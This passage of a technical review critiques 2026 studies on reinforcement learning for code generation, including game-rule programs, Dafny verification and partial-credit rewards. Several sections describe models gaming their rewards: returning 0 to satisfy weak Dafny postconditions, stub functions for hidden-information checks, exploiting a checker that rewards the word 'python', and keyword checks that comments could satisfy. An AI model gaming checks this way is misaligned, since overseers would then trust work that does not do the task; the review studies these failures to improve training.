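$$0.15 + 0.25\times0.75 + 0.30\times0.2 + 0 \approx 0.40.$$

If the program's random-play score were 0.4, the later tiers would add nothing and the reward would be 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25. For games without hidden information, the weights of the other three tiers are scaled up to add to 1. A program can then earn 0.57 from the first two tiers without following any of the game's rules.

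The second gate is also quite loose. A crash fails only one of the random-play checks, so a program that crashes can still score above 0.5. The paper includes a program that the final model wrote for Quadranto, a game with hidden positions. It crashes before the first move because its `get_legal_actions` looks up `game_over`, which the initial state doesn't contain. Yet the model's programs for this game average 80.8 per cent on random play. This is probably because a program that crashes immediately fails the crash check but passes the others by default, as there are no moves to examine. The main text lists five checks (an appendix lists four), and passing four out of five would give 80 per cent. Across the four versions of the small model and the seven test games, 22 of the 28 random-play averages lie between 72 and 83 per cent, so this tier may have measured very little.

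### Results on seven held-out games

The dataset has 30 games. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference program for each, which was repaired until it passed a test suite. Serapio and colleagues used 23 games for training, including chess, Connect Four and Leduc poker, and kept seven for testing. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT alone, GRPO alone, and SFT followed by GRPO.

The model received very little training. If each game supplies one example, as the paper implies, two passes of SFT in batches of four amount to about 12 updates. GRPO sampled eight programs per prompt, or 368 programs over two passes.

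Each model then wrote 25 programs for each test game. The table gives percentages. The overall score is the plain average of the tiers that apply to a game, not the weighted and gated training reward.

| Model | Overall | 95% interval | Static | Random play | Scenarios | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.3 | 44.3–50.3 | 77.5 | 70.2 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| SFT | 49.0 | 46.4–51.6 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
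| RL alone | 50.4 | 48.3–52.4 | 83.3 | 75.3 | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 53.2 | 51.0–55.4 | 86.3 | 75.1 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 64.1–69.4 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 33.8 | 14.0 |

Most of the overall score of 53.2 per cent comes from the first two tiers, and the paper doesn't report how many programs passed every check, so the score doesn't mean that half the programs work. Serapio and colleagues also added missing import lines before testing, because many of the base model's programs failed for that reason alone. The static scores would have been lower without this change.

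SFT followed by reinforcement learning scores 5.9 points higher than the base model. Treating the programs as independent samples gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 10 points for that difference. The combination scores 2.8 points higher than reinforcement learning alone, with an interval from just below zero to about 6, so the evidence that SFT helps as a first stage is weaker. Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning alone is clearly better than the base model. These intervals don't account for differences between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

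GPT-4o was an old model by May 2026, so its scores say little about what the best systems could do.

### Shifted and familiar games

Serapio and colleagues call five of the test games out-of-distribution and two, Gin Rummy and the board game Y, in-distribution. They don't report separate averages for the two groups, but these are easy to calculate from their results for individual games.

| Model | Overall, shifted | Overall, familiar | Scenarios, shifted | Scenarios, familiar |
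|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.1 | 42.9 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| SFT | 51.9 | 41.9 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| RL alone | 50.9 | 49.1 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| SFT, then RL | 53.2 | 53.1 | 13.2 | 17.2 |

On the shifted games, SFT did slightly better than reinforcement learning alone, contrary to what Chu and colleagues' results would suggest. Reinforcement learning ranks higher overall because SFT did badly on Gin Rummy. Without that game, SFT averages 53.5 per cent and reinforcement learning 52.6.

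Even the base model scored higher on the shifted games, so the labels have little to do with difficulty. Lehrach and colleagues, who invented four of the five, used "out-of-distribution" to mean that no source code for the game was online. Serapio and colleagues, who designed the fifth, Converge, with Gemini 3 Pro, keep the label because these games appeared after the release of Qwen2.5. A game can be new in this sense and still resemble old ones. Generalized Tic-Tac-Toe requires four in a row on a 6 × 6 board, and the training games include tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Gin Rummy is well known, but none of the training games has its melds or scoring.

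None of the seven games were used in SFT or reinforcement learning, so "familiar" means only that the model had probably read about the game during pretraining.

### The syntax error in Gin Rummy

SFT lowered the static score on Gin Rummy from 49.7 to 31.4 per cent. Serapio and colleagues read some of the programs and found errors like this one:

```
["Draw stock", "Draw upcard", "Action: " + card for card in state["deck"]]
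```

Python allows a list of separate items, or a list built by a `for` expression, but not a mixture of the two inside one pair of brackets. The correct version builds two lists and joins them:

```
["Draw stock", "Draw upcard"] + ["Action: " + card for card in state["deck"]]
```

The mistake is only a few characters long, but it stops the whole file from compiling. Serapio and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, and think the model forced Gin Rummy into a pattern it had learned from the training programs. They may be right, but a dozen updates is not much training to cause overfitting, and they inspected only a sample of the programs.

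The training reward is 0 for any program that doesn't load, so reinforcement learning directly discourages errors that prevent loading. It raised the static score to 67.4 per cent, with or without SFT first. But none of the small model's programs passed any Gin Rummy scenarios after reinforcement learning, and none of GPT-4o's programs passed any either.

### Did the models learn the rules?

Serapio and colleagues write that reinforcement learning alone generally improved adherence to the rules in all games except Quadranto. Their own scenario scores don't support this:

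| Game | Base | SFT | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Tic-Tac-Toe | 17.7 | 26.3 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Converge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Generalized Chess | 1.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 20.8 |
| Quadranto | 16.8 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 15.2 |
| Hand of War | 5.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Y | 16.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Gin Rummy | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reinforcement learning alone lowered the score on four of the seven games. Some of the changes in both directions were tiny, and the average fell only slightly, from 8.5 to 8.4.

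The claim that the two stages together improve adherence has better support, but nearly all of the gain comes from Generalized Chess and Y. Without Generalized Chess, the shifted games average 11.4 per cent both for SFT alone and for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't explain why Generalized Chess improved so much.

The scenarios are a weak test. Generalized Tic-Tac-Toe has seven, and two only check that the game is not yet over and that the right player moves next. A program that alternates turns and never declares a winner would pass both and score 28.6 per cent. All four versions of the small model average less than that, so their scores do not show that any program could recognise a win. The other five cover rows, columns and only one diagonal direction, so a program that ignored the other diagonal direction would pass all seven.

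Serapio and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may be incomplete or wrong, since a language model wrote them. A wrong scenario would be worse than a missing one, because it would penalise correct programs and reward those that make the same mistake.

They also trained a version without the scenario tier to test whether the tier mattered. Scenario scores for the seven games average 10.6 per cent without the tier, and the summary row of the comparison gives 13.0 per cent with it, a difference of about 2.4 points from only five programs per game. The summary row also gives 3.3 per cent without the tier, which doesn't match the results for the seven games and makes the effect look much larger. The scenario tier was the only one designed to teach the rules, but the models may have learned what they did about them without it.

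### Stub functions for hidden information

Many programs contained only a stub for `resample_history`. Some returned an empty list, and others returned a fixed sequence of moves or the player's own recorded actions, with a comment that this was "for simplicity". Serapio and colleagues added a check for such stubs and describe it as a penalty. In the pseudocode, though, a stub only loses the credit for the fourth tier, so it scores the same as a genuine attempt that fails every check. The check may also miss stubs that return a fixed sequence, since that isn't an empty list.

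Even stubs can earn some credit, because one of the four checks tests only whether the returned moves are legal, and a fixed sequence can pass it without agreeing with anything the player saw. On Gin Rummy, the final model scored 9 per cent in this tier, up from 3 per cent for the base model. But the samples that Serapio and colleagues inspected still returned constant moves or the last action, so the rise is poor evidence that the model had learned to reason about hidden cards. They suggest that so small a model may lack the ability, in which case reinforcement learning could not bring it out.

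They also interpret the comments as a sign that the models recognise their own limitations. I doubt the comments show this, since programmers often leave similar notes in unfinished code and a model could be copying the habit.

This tier also doesn't check whether `get_observations` reveals too much, a gap that Serapio and colleagues plan to close. A poker program that showed both players all the cards would make `resample_history` easier to write, because there would be nothing left to guess.

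### More training games and a larger gain

The closest earlier experiment, *Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs* (Tanaka and Simo-Serra, 2025), had many more training games (410, plus 100 for testing). Its 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote game descriptions in the language of Ludii, a board game system, instead of Python. The reward was the share of the text that parsed before the first grammatical error, plus a gameplay score. A game that didn't function got no gameplay score. For the others, the checker played at random and compared five statistics, such as how much of the board the players used and how often somebody won, with those of the reference game.

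After SFT, 54.3 per cent of the descriptions compiled and 52.0 per cent described a working game. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 71.3 and 70.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from the grammar reward, which alone raised them to 69.0 and 66.3 per cent.

The number of similar training games seems to have mattered. The share of games that functioned rose from 75.0 to 88.1 per cent for games about forming lines, which had 113 training examples, and from 11.1 to 22.2 per cent for puzzles, which had 13. Serapio and colleagues had only 23 games in total.

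A game can function but have the wrong rules. Tanaka and Simo-Serra's model wrote a functioning version of the Knight's Tour, a puzzle in which a knight must visit every square once, but the knight moved incorrectly and the player could never win. Their comparison also lacks a baseline with the same amount of additional SFT.

### A program that passes random play and loses

Serapio and colleagues never used their programs to play, so nobody knows how well a planner would play using a program with a given score. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how much a program's score and its usefulness to a planner can differ. The test game was a variant of Generalized Chess with an added tie-break that gives the win to the side with more material when the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of games between competent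 players.

GPT-5.4 wrote a program from rules that left out the tie-break. The program could match the real game on every move of a random sample if the tie-break never came up in the sample. A planner using an equivalent program won 40.4 per cent of its games against a planner using the full rules, compared with the 49.5 per cent expected in an even match.

If a rule decides a share $p$ of random games, the chance that $N$ such games all miss it is $(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.025$, that is 60 per cent for the 20 games in Serapio and colleagues' training reward and 8 per cent for the 100 in their evaluation. But Aguilar Martín compared each move with the real game, whereas Serapio and colleagues' random play has no real game to compare with, so it would miss the omission however many games it ran. Only a scenario that reached the move limit could reveal it.

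Hidden information adds to the problem. In a small game built for the purpose, a wrong function for inferring the hidden state passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, and the planner that relied on it lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the error.

Saving money is also a weaker reason to use a small model than it looks, because all of Aguilar Martín's experiments, including the programs that GPT-5.4 wrote, cost about $2 in model fees.

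## Programs that verify without solving the task, May 2026

In a master's thesis from May 2026, Tan trained a model on Dafny's verdicts and found that the model earned full reward for programs that did not do what the task described. A proof covers every input, so it can check rules that seldom matter in random play, but it can miss a rule that nobody wrote into the specification. Tan's model received its specifications with the tasks and lost its reward if it changed them, whereas Yan and colleagues' models had written weak specifications themselves.

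### A reward that rose from 0.022 to 0.581

The tasks were APPS problems translated into Dafny, taken from the Vericoding Benchmark, a collection of specifications for which a model has to write verified code. Each prompt contained an English description, a formal specification, a method with an empty body, and sometimes a few helper functions. Tan used 618 prompts for training and 265 for validation, and started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without any SFT on Dafny. The model wrote eight programs per prompt, and each scored 1.0 if it verified, 0.1 if it built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. A program also scored 0 if it altered a `requires` or `ensures` clause, or contained `assume false` or `{:verify false}`, which let code pass without a real proof.

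With one attempt per validation task, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the training reward had risen from 0.595 to 0.752, which suggests overfitting.

These averages are not pass rates, because they include the credit for building. Let $v$ be the share of programs that verified. If all the others at least built, then

$$v + 0.1\,(1-v) = 0.581,$$

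which gives $v = 0.534$. If none of the others built, $v$ is 0.581. So between 53 and 58 per cent of the programs verified at the best checkpoint. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash verified 36.9 per cent of the benchmark's APPS tasks with five attempts at each. Training on similar tasks could explain some of the 7B model's lead, but it is a surprisingly large one for a model that could hardly write Dafny before.

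### Returning zero and calling the helper

At every validation checkpoint, Tan logged the model's outputs for the same five prompts. The programs quickly became short and then barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. One task, called Cowbell Packing, had a single postcondition, which required the result to be non-negative. Leaving out the precondition, the task and the model's solution look like this:

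```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny is right to accept the program, since 0 is non-negative. But the program ignores its inputs and packs no cowbells.

In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification contained the answer as a helper function:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{
  a * b - a - b + 1
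}

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but only the cowbell program is wrong. The farm program computes exactly what the specification asks for, and a programmer might well write the same line. The problem is that the model did not have to work anything out, so the reward is little evidence of whether it could have found the formula itself.

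Tan also noticed a drift towards code that builds but does not verify. The credit of 0.1 encourages this, since GRPO can magnify even small credits. Five prompts out of 265 are enough to show that these things happened, but not how often, and the thesis gives no estimate of how much of the 0.581 came from flawed tasks.

### Raw and strict success

To separate real solutions from hacks, Tan distinguishes two measures. Raw success means that Dafny verifies the program. Strict success also requires the model to have left the signature and specification intact and to have avoided constructs that bypass the proof. The hack rate is the share of raw successes that are not strict:

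$$\text{hack rate} = \Pr(\text{not strict} \mid \text{raw success}).$$

If 60 of 100 programs verify and 6 of those 60 do so only because the model changed `ensures sorted(a)` to `ensures true`, the raw success rate is 60 per cent, the strict rate is 54 per cent and the hack rate is 10 per cent (6 of 60).

The thesis gives no values for the hack rate, and its definition excludes the two programs above. Both left the specification unchanged and used no forbidden construct, so they count as strict successes. The training reward already enforced most of the strict criteria, so the hack rate in this run could have been close to zero even if half the tasks had specifications as weak as Cowbell Packing's.

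### Training on filtered tasks

Tan therefore filtered the tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5 to score all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding Benchmark from 0 to 3 for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks that were faithful, not trivial and leaked little, and used 919 of them for training. Only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks were kept, a smaller share than from any other source.

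On the filtered tasks, the 7B model's validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline. Tan attributes the lower rewards to the filter, which removed the easy gains and left a more accurate signal but fewer successes to learn from. But the prompts had also changed to request the code in JSON, a structured text format, and the tasks came from eight sources instead of one.

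The final rewards of 0.090 and 0.097 are close to 0.1, the reward a model would earn if its code always built but never verified. The thesis later treats 9.7 per cent as a pass rate, but the true pass rate could be anywhere from 0 to 9.7 per cent.

### Four attempts with error messages

In the last experiment, the model could make up to four attempts at a task. After a failure it saw the original problem, its latest program and Dafny's error messages. Apart from a penalty for very long outputs, the rewards were as follows:

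| Outcome of an attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verifies on attempt $t$ | $0.75^{\,t-1}$ |
| Builds but does not verify | 0.1 |
| Does not build | 0 |
| Is not valid JSON | −0.1 |
| Changes the specification or bypasses the proof | −0.5 |

A success is therefore worth 1 on the first attempt and 0.42 on the fourth.

The thesis's abstract compares two different runs when it says the verified pass rate improved from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. The 9.7 is the final reward of the earlier run, which used a 7B model and one attempt per task. The new run used a 30B model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and counted a task as solved if any of four attempts verified. By that measure, the 30B model started at 5.4 per cent, peaked at 32.5 and finished at 31.1. Tan acknowledges that the two runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the extra turns.

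Part of the rise came from learning the output format. About 70 per cent of the validation attempts were invalid JSON at first, and 1 or 2 per cent were at the end. The share of attempts that built rose from about 5 to 67 per cent, while the share that verified reached only about 10 per cent.

The model hardly learned to repair its programs. In 320 logged validation episodes, its first attempt succeeded 87 times, and only 3 of the other 233 episodes ended in a verified program. In the training logs, the model cut its program down to almost nothing after more than half of its failed first attempts, perhaps partly because an empty body that builds still earns a reward of 0.1. In RLEF, by contrast, the smaller model's whole improvement came from using several turns.

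The thesis's introduction also announces SFT on selected Dafny examples and distillation from stronger models. The training chapter reports no results for either, so the thesis offers no evidence on whether reinforcement learning does better than SFT at this task.

### Agreement with the specification, not the intention

A sound verifier certifies only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification captures what the task's author intended, so none of this is a fault in Dafny. Programmers faced this problem well before anyone trained models on proofs. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. When researchers disabled the code that catches duplicate requests, the system still passed verification.

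Silva and colleagues built a tool that looks for gaps in Dafny specifications. To show that a specification is weak, it makes small changes to a working program until it finds a version that still verifies but returns a different output on some valid input. Anyone can confirm the result by rerunning Dafny and both programs. To show that a specification is strong, the tool extends VeriEquivBench's check that the specification allows only one output for each input.

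Of 3,910 methods from two collections, 3,323 (85 per cent) had weak specifications. Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 70.2 per cent of the specifications labelled strong were actually weak. One of these specifications was for a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder. Its only postcondition was that the result is non-negative, so a program that always returns 0 verifies.

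A specification that is weak in this sense may be harmless, and a strong one can still be wrong or reveal the answer. The farm specification permits exactly one output per input and would pass the test.

Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, has the same problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five collections of theorems and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault, such as contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. They also describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let incomplete proofs through and affected at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

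### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Wrong verdicts do not always ruin training. Suppose a checker accepts a share $t$ of correct outputs and a share $f$ of wrong ones. On average, a correct output then earns $t$ and a wrong one $f$, so the useful signal is the difference

$$J = t - f.$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that learning mostly just slows down when $J$ is positive, stalls when $J$ is zero, and goes backwards when $J$ is negative. For the same $J$, accepting wrong outputs often does more damage than rejecting correct ones.

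This analysis assumes that errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one experiment it cites (Lv and colleagues, 2025), flipping the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final mathematics score only from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent, although a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), also covered by the survey, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. Almost all the training studies in the survey used Qwen models, mostly on mathematics, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to other models or tasks.

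The error in Cowbell Packing is one that a model can trigger. Dafny always accepts `result := 0`, but it may reject a genuine algorithm because it cannot prove that the loops terminate or stay within bounds. On such a task, the wrong program can earn a higher reward than the right one.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much milder effects with ordinary tests. Zhang trained a 1.5B Qwen model on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the original three or so tests per task as the reward and once with about a hundred extra tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the audited programs that had been wrongly rewarded contained real bugs. Yet the two trained versions differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow, even when training continued from 400 to 800 steps, and the untrained model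 already made the same mistakes. Training had apparently not taught the model to target gaps in the tests.

One possible reason for the difference is that each weak MBPP test suite lets through different bugs, whereas returning a constant can work on any task with a loose enough postcondition. Correct solutions were also much rarer in Dafny, so the model had little else to learn from. But Tan's evidence is five prompts from one run, and Zhang's comes only from small models on short problems, so neither shows how common the problem is.

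SFT on outputs that passed the tests has the same weakness. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 of the passing bug fixes that other researchers had used to fine-tune a coding agent. A language model classified 6.9 per cent of them as wrong, including one that made an exception for the exact path in the test. This kind of SFT would be the fairest baseline for reinforcement learning, but it also trains on wrong programs that its checker misses.

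### Repairing the checks

Better tests can block wrong fixes, but new tests are often faulty themselves. When Rajan had a language model write such tests, 61.9 per cent of them also failed on the correct fix. Running every new test on both the correct and the wrong fix identifies the faulty ones, and this produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in that agent's data.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong code (a rank correlation of 0.80). One could check a Dafny task in the same way by sampling programs that verify and running them on a few inputs with known answers, which would expose the cowbell program.

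Other methods leave the checker unchanged and correct the training update for the checker's estimated error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, this helps when errors are close to random, but it failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. They also say that nobody had tested it against errors that a model can exploit.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is not, in general, enough to detect wrongly accepted outputs. In Tan's run, for instance, a reward of 1 for returning 0 looks the same as one for a real solution. Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which separately judge whether some outputs are correct, and use them to adjust the update. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers even when the audits covered only part of the outputs.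 A reward from October 2026 goes further and gives audits precedence over the verifier.

Occasional audits may come too late, though. In the "python" experiments, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth step turned some permanent plateaus into delays. Preventing collapse required a perfect check every second step, and even then the model kept writing the word "python".

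## Partial credit against pass or fail in ordinary code, May to November 2026

The main argument for a binary reward is that a model gains nothing by stopping short of a full pass. Tan's model, which drifted towards code that built but did not verify, shows why this matters. The main argument for partial credit is that it can still rank the rollouts in a group when all of them fail. *Beyond Binary* makes this argument for code judged by tests.

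*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) offers the most direct comparison. It trained several models with a binary reward and with a reward based on the share of tests passed. The pass-rate reward did better early in training, but by the end it was only slightly ahead on pass@1 and was behind on pass@k at larger k. For a 7B model trained with GRPO, the two rewards gave different outcomes on only 97 training tasks, so partial credit mostly changed how quickly the model learned, not what it could solve. However, that model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and probably succeeded often enough for a binary reward to work.

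### Repairing builds without tests

In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix C and C++ projects that fail to compile. The typical project has over 1,300 source files, and the typical fix changes three lines. The agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, has up to 50 steps in which to read and edit files, run commands and compile the project.

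The projects came without usable tests, and compiling a patch doesn't show whether it fixes the error or just comments out the failing line. A second language model, Kimi K2.5, therefore compares each patch that compiles with a trimmed version of the developers' own fix. A patch scores 0 if it does not compile, 0.5 if it only compiles, and 1 if Kimi also judges it equivalent to that fix. Because the full score depends on a language model's judgement, the reward is not fully verifiable. When people labelled 400 compiling patches, their labels matched Kimi's on 90 per cent. They rejected 24 of the 200 patches that Kimi had accepted, including 11 that only suppressed the error.

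One run rewarded patches only for compiling. The share that compiled rose quickly and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stagnated or fell slightly. A second run used the layered reward and improved more steadily. At step 239, Li and colleagues split this run into three branches. One kept the layered reward, one switched to a binary reward for correct repairs, and one kept the layers and added scores for individual steps. The table gives percentages on 400 held-out tasks. The untrained model repaired 38.5 per cent of them.

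| Reward after the split | Correct repairs | Compiles | Edits that apply cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 47.5 | 84.25 | 71.7 |
| Layered | 48.0 | 86.25 | 81.1 |
| Layered, with step scores | 53.0 | 89.75 | 84.7 |

The layered branch repaired only two more tasks than the binary one. Li and colleagues argue that the binary reward removes a signal the model needs, and the agent did use its editing tool less well with that reward. But the binary branch started from a checkpoint already trained with the layered reward, so the experiment tests only whether the middle level is still useful late in training, not whether training needs it at the start.

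By the time of the split, the middle reward level may have made little difference. Suppose that four of eight patches are correct, three only compile and one fails. The layered reward gives them advantages of about +0.90, −0.54 and −1.98 respectively, and the binary reward gives +1, −1 and −1. Both discourage patches that only compile. A binary reward might also have worked from the beginning. If the untrained model repaired every task 38.5 per cent of the time, only 2 per cent of groups of eight would contain no success. The real share would be higher, because tasks differ in difficulty and the researchers had removed overly simple ones from the training set.

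The step scores had a larger effect. Kimi rates each of the agent's actions from 0 to 1, but only in rollouts that compile. The ratings change how strongly training updates each step, but not the rollout's advantage. If three steps of equal length score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their weights in a good rollout are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. In a bad rollout the order reverses, so the worst step gets the largest penalty.

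The agent trained with step scores repaired 36 tasks that the layered branch missed, while the layered branch repaired 16 that it missed. It also needed fewer steps, averaging 17.0 instead of 23.5. A difference this large is unlikely to come from the choice of test tasks, although each branch was trained only once. The gain comes from a stronger model's scores for each step, so it is not evidence for layered checks. The paper's headline rise, from 38.5 to 53.5 per cent, combines this gain with the effect of all the earlier training.

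Li and colleagues tried two forms of distillation but did not run SFT. Both forms trained the model, token by token, towards what it would have written after seeing a hint about the fix. They started from the checkpoint at the split and ended at about 35 and 36 per cent, below even the untrained model. Both also kept the reinforcement learning reward, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary SFT. All the test tasks came from the same build system as the training tasks, so Li and colleagues did not test the model under distribution shift.

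### A ladder for unfamiliar libraries

A binary reward did much worse in a study by Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, which trained Qwen3-32B separately on each of 12 little-known Python libraries. Asked to name a class or function from one of them, the untrained model was right 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for the popular library NumPy. The method finds sequences of calls that fit together and lets the model choose a whole sequence, called an option, as a single action. Training starts with single calls and works up to complete programs. The main reward depends on how far a program gets:

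| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Parses, but an import fails | 0.1 |
| Crashes | 0.3 |
| Runs, but returns nothing | 0.5 |
| Returns a value of the right type | 0.7 |
| Passes the generated tests | 1.0 |

Smaller terms reward concise code and agreement with the other outputs in the group.

A program generates the tests from the library's type annotations and source code, without human-written examples. One test checks that filtering a table does not add rows, and another that repeating a call gives the same result. A program that filters on the wrong value can pass both. Kadam compared the output of programs that passed with that of a reference solution. The outputs matched for 91.2 per cent of these programs overall, but for only 76.6 per cent of complete programs.

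Pass@1 was 34.2 per cent with a binary reward, 61.4 per cent with the full reward and 28.5 per cent for the untrained model. The binary version also lacked the terms for concise code and agreement, so the 27-point gap overstates what the ladder itself adds. Still, plain GRPO with only the ladder as its reward, and no options or curriculum, reached 52.7 per cent, which suggests that the ladder matters a good deal. This fits the argument for partial credit, because the untrained model solved only 42.1 per cent of tasks within ten attempts and many training groups would have contained no success.

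The ladder also gives 0.7 to a program that returns the right type of value but the wrong answer. Kadam looked for signs that the models were exploiting this. Among programs that returned the right type, 18.2 per cent had the wrong output after plain GRPO and 8.1 per cent after the full method. The full method did not make this problem worse, but the check did not include a model trained with binary rewards for comparison.

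To test the models on a different set of tasks, Kadam collected 132 from the libraries' official tutorials, which were not used in training, and graded programs by their output. The full method solved 51.8 per cent, plain GRPO 43.6 and the untrained model 21.4. This is a fairly small shift because the libraries were the same. The study has no plain SFT baseline. The closest comparison is Gorilla, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model to use retrieved documentation. Gorilla scored 47.2 on the original tasks.

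### Rare languages after SFT

SFT is another way to deal with a shortage of successes. *Selective Left-Shift* (Samaraweera, Supun and Perera, 2026) taught Qwen3-8B to write Julia, a language for scientific computing, and Ballerina, a language for network services that barely appears in pretraining data. Stronger models wrote fewer than 1,000 SFT examples per language, and only programs that passed their tests were kept. GRPO then trained the model on about 500 programming problems.

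The GRPO reward is the share of tests passed plus a smaller credit for building. This credit is fixed for programs that compile, and programs that don't compile get more of it the fewer compiler errors they have. However, training ignores any group without a fully correct program, because Samaraweera and colleagues wanted to avoid reinforcing the "least bad" failure, such as a program that hardcodes common outputs. Partial credit therefore only affects how failures rank in groups that contain a fully correct program.

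The table gives pass@1 as a percentage. MultiPL-E consists of fairly simple functions. Ag-LCB consists of harder competition problems, which are closer to those used for reinforcement learning.

| Test | Base | SFT | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia, MultiPL-E | 44.0 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Julia, Ag-LCB | 9.0 | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Ballerina, MultiPL-E | 4.4 | 56.0 | 49.7 |
| Ballerina, Ag-LCB | 2.9 | 9.9 | 25.0 |

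Reinforcement learning roughly doubled both Ag-LCB scores, but the Ballerina model no longer solved ten of the 89 simpler problems that the SFT model had solved. Samaraweera and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade because Ag-LCB is much harder. The loss may mean that training on competition problems narrowed the model's skills, although there was no such loss in Julia.

The credit for fewer compiler errors probably contributed little in Julia. SFT had already reduced the share of MultiPL-E programs with syntax or compilation errors from 45.9 to 0.6 per cent, and the share stayed at 0.6 per cent after reinforcement learning. No experiment was run without the credit, so its effect in Ballerina is unknown.

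The choice of problems mattered much more. When Samaraweera and colleagues replaced the selected problems with ones of random difficulty, the score after reinforcement learning fell from 68.6 to 52.2 per cent, below the 57.9 per cent after SFT alone. The study also has no run that continues SFT on solutions to the reinforcement learning problems, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the method and how much from the extra problems.

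### A strict gate for reusable solvers

Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, found a case where partial credit for near-misses seems to have done harm. The task is to choose a set of items whose value depends partly on how pairs of them interact, under rules such as "these two exclude each other". Qwen2.5-Coder-14B has to write a program that can solve any problem of this kind. The reward is

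$$R = 0.1\,F + 0.2\,E + 0.7\,Q.$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the answer has the right format, and $E$ combines credits for running, producing valid output and obeying the rules. The quality score $Q$ ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the value of the chosen set, but it is 0 if the set breaks any rule.

Two parts of $E$ steer the model away from easy but poor methods. A program loses 0.2 if it appears to sort the items by their individual values and ignore the interactions. It gains 0.2 if it contains a word such as "graph" or "neighbor", and this bonus shrinks to a fifth after 40 per cent of training. Both checks only search the program's text, so a comment containing the right word would satisfy them. Shrinking the bonus limits what a model can gain by exploiting it, and the weight of 0.2 on $E$ reduces both terms to 0.04 in the total reward. That could still matter under GRPO, which can magnify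 small differences.

After training, 97.8 per cent of the model's answers obeyed every rule, and their value was on average 5.0 per cent below the best known. The untrained model, with 64 attempts per problem, reached 85.6 per cent and a gap of 28.7 per cent. When Massoudi and colleagues replaced the strict gate with a soft one that deducted 0.15 from $Q$ for each broken rule, the share of answers that obeyed every rule fell to 57.4 per cent. The strict gate had given the model enough signal to learn from, because 86 per cent of the groups of 64 programs contained at least one that obeyed every rule.

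Massoudi and colleagues attribute much of their success to the penalty for lazy sorting. Without the text checks, the share of valid answers fell to 74.8 per cent, but that version also dropped the separate deductions for broken rules, so the fall can't be attributed to the penalty alone. The method is also unstable. When $Q$ was scaled differently, two of three training runs fell to between 55 and 58 per cent, while the third reached 98.5. Because runs can differ this much, three are too few to confirm the soft-gate result.

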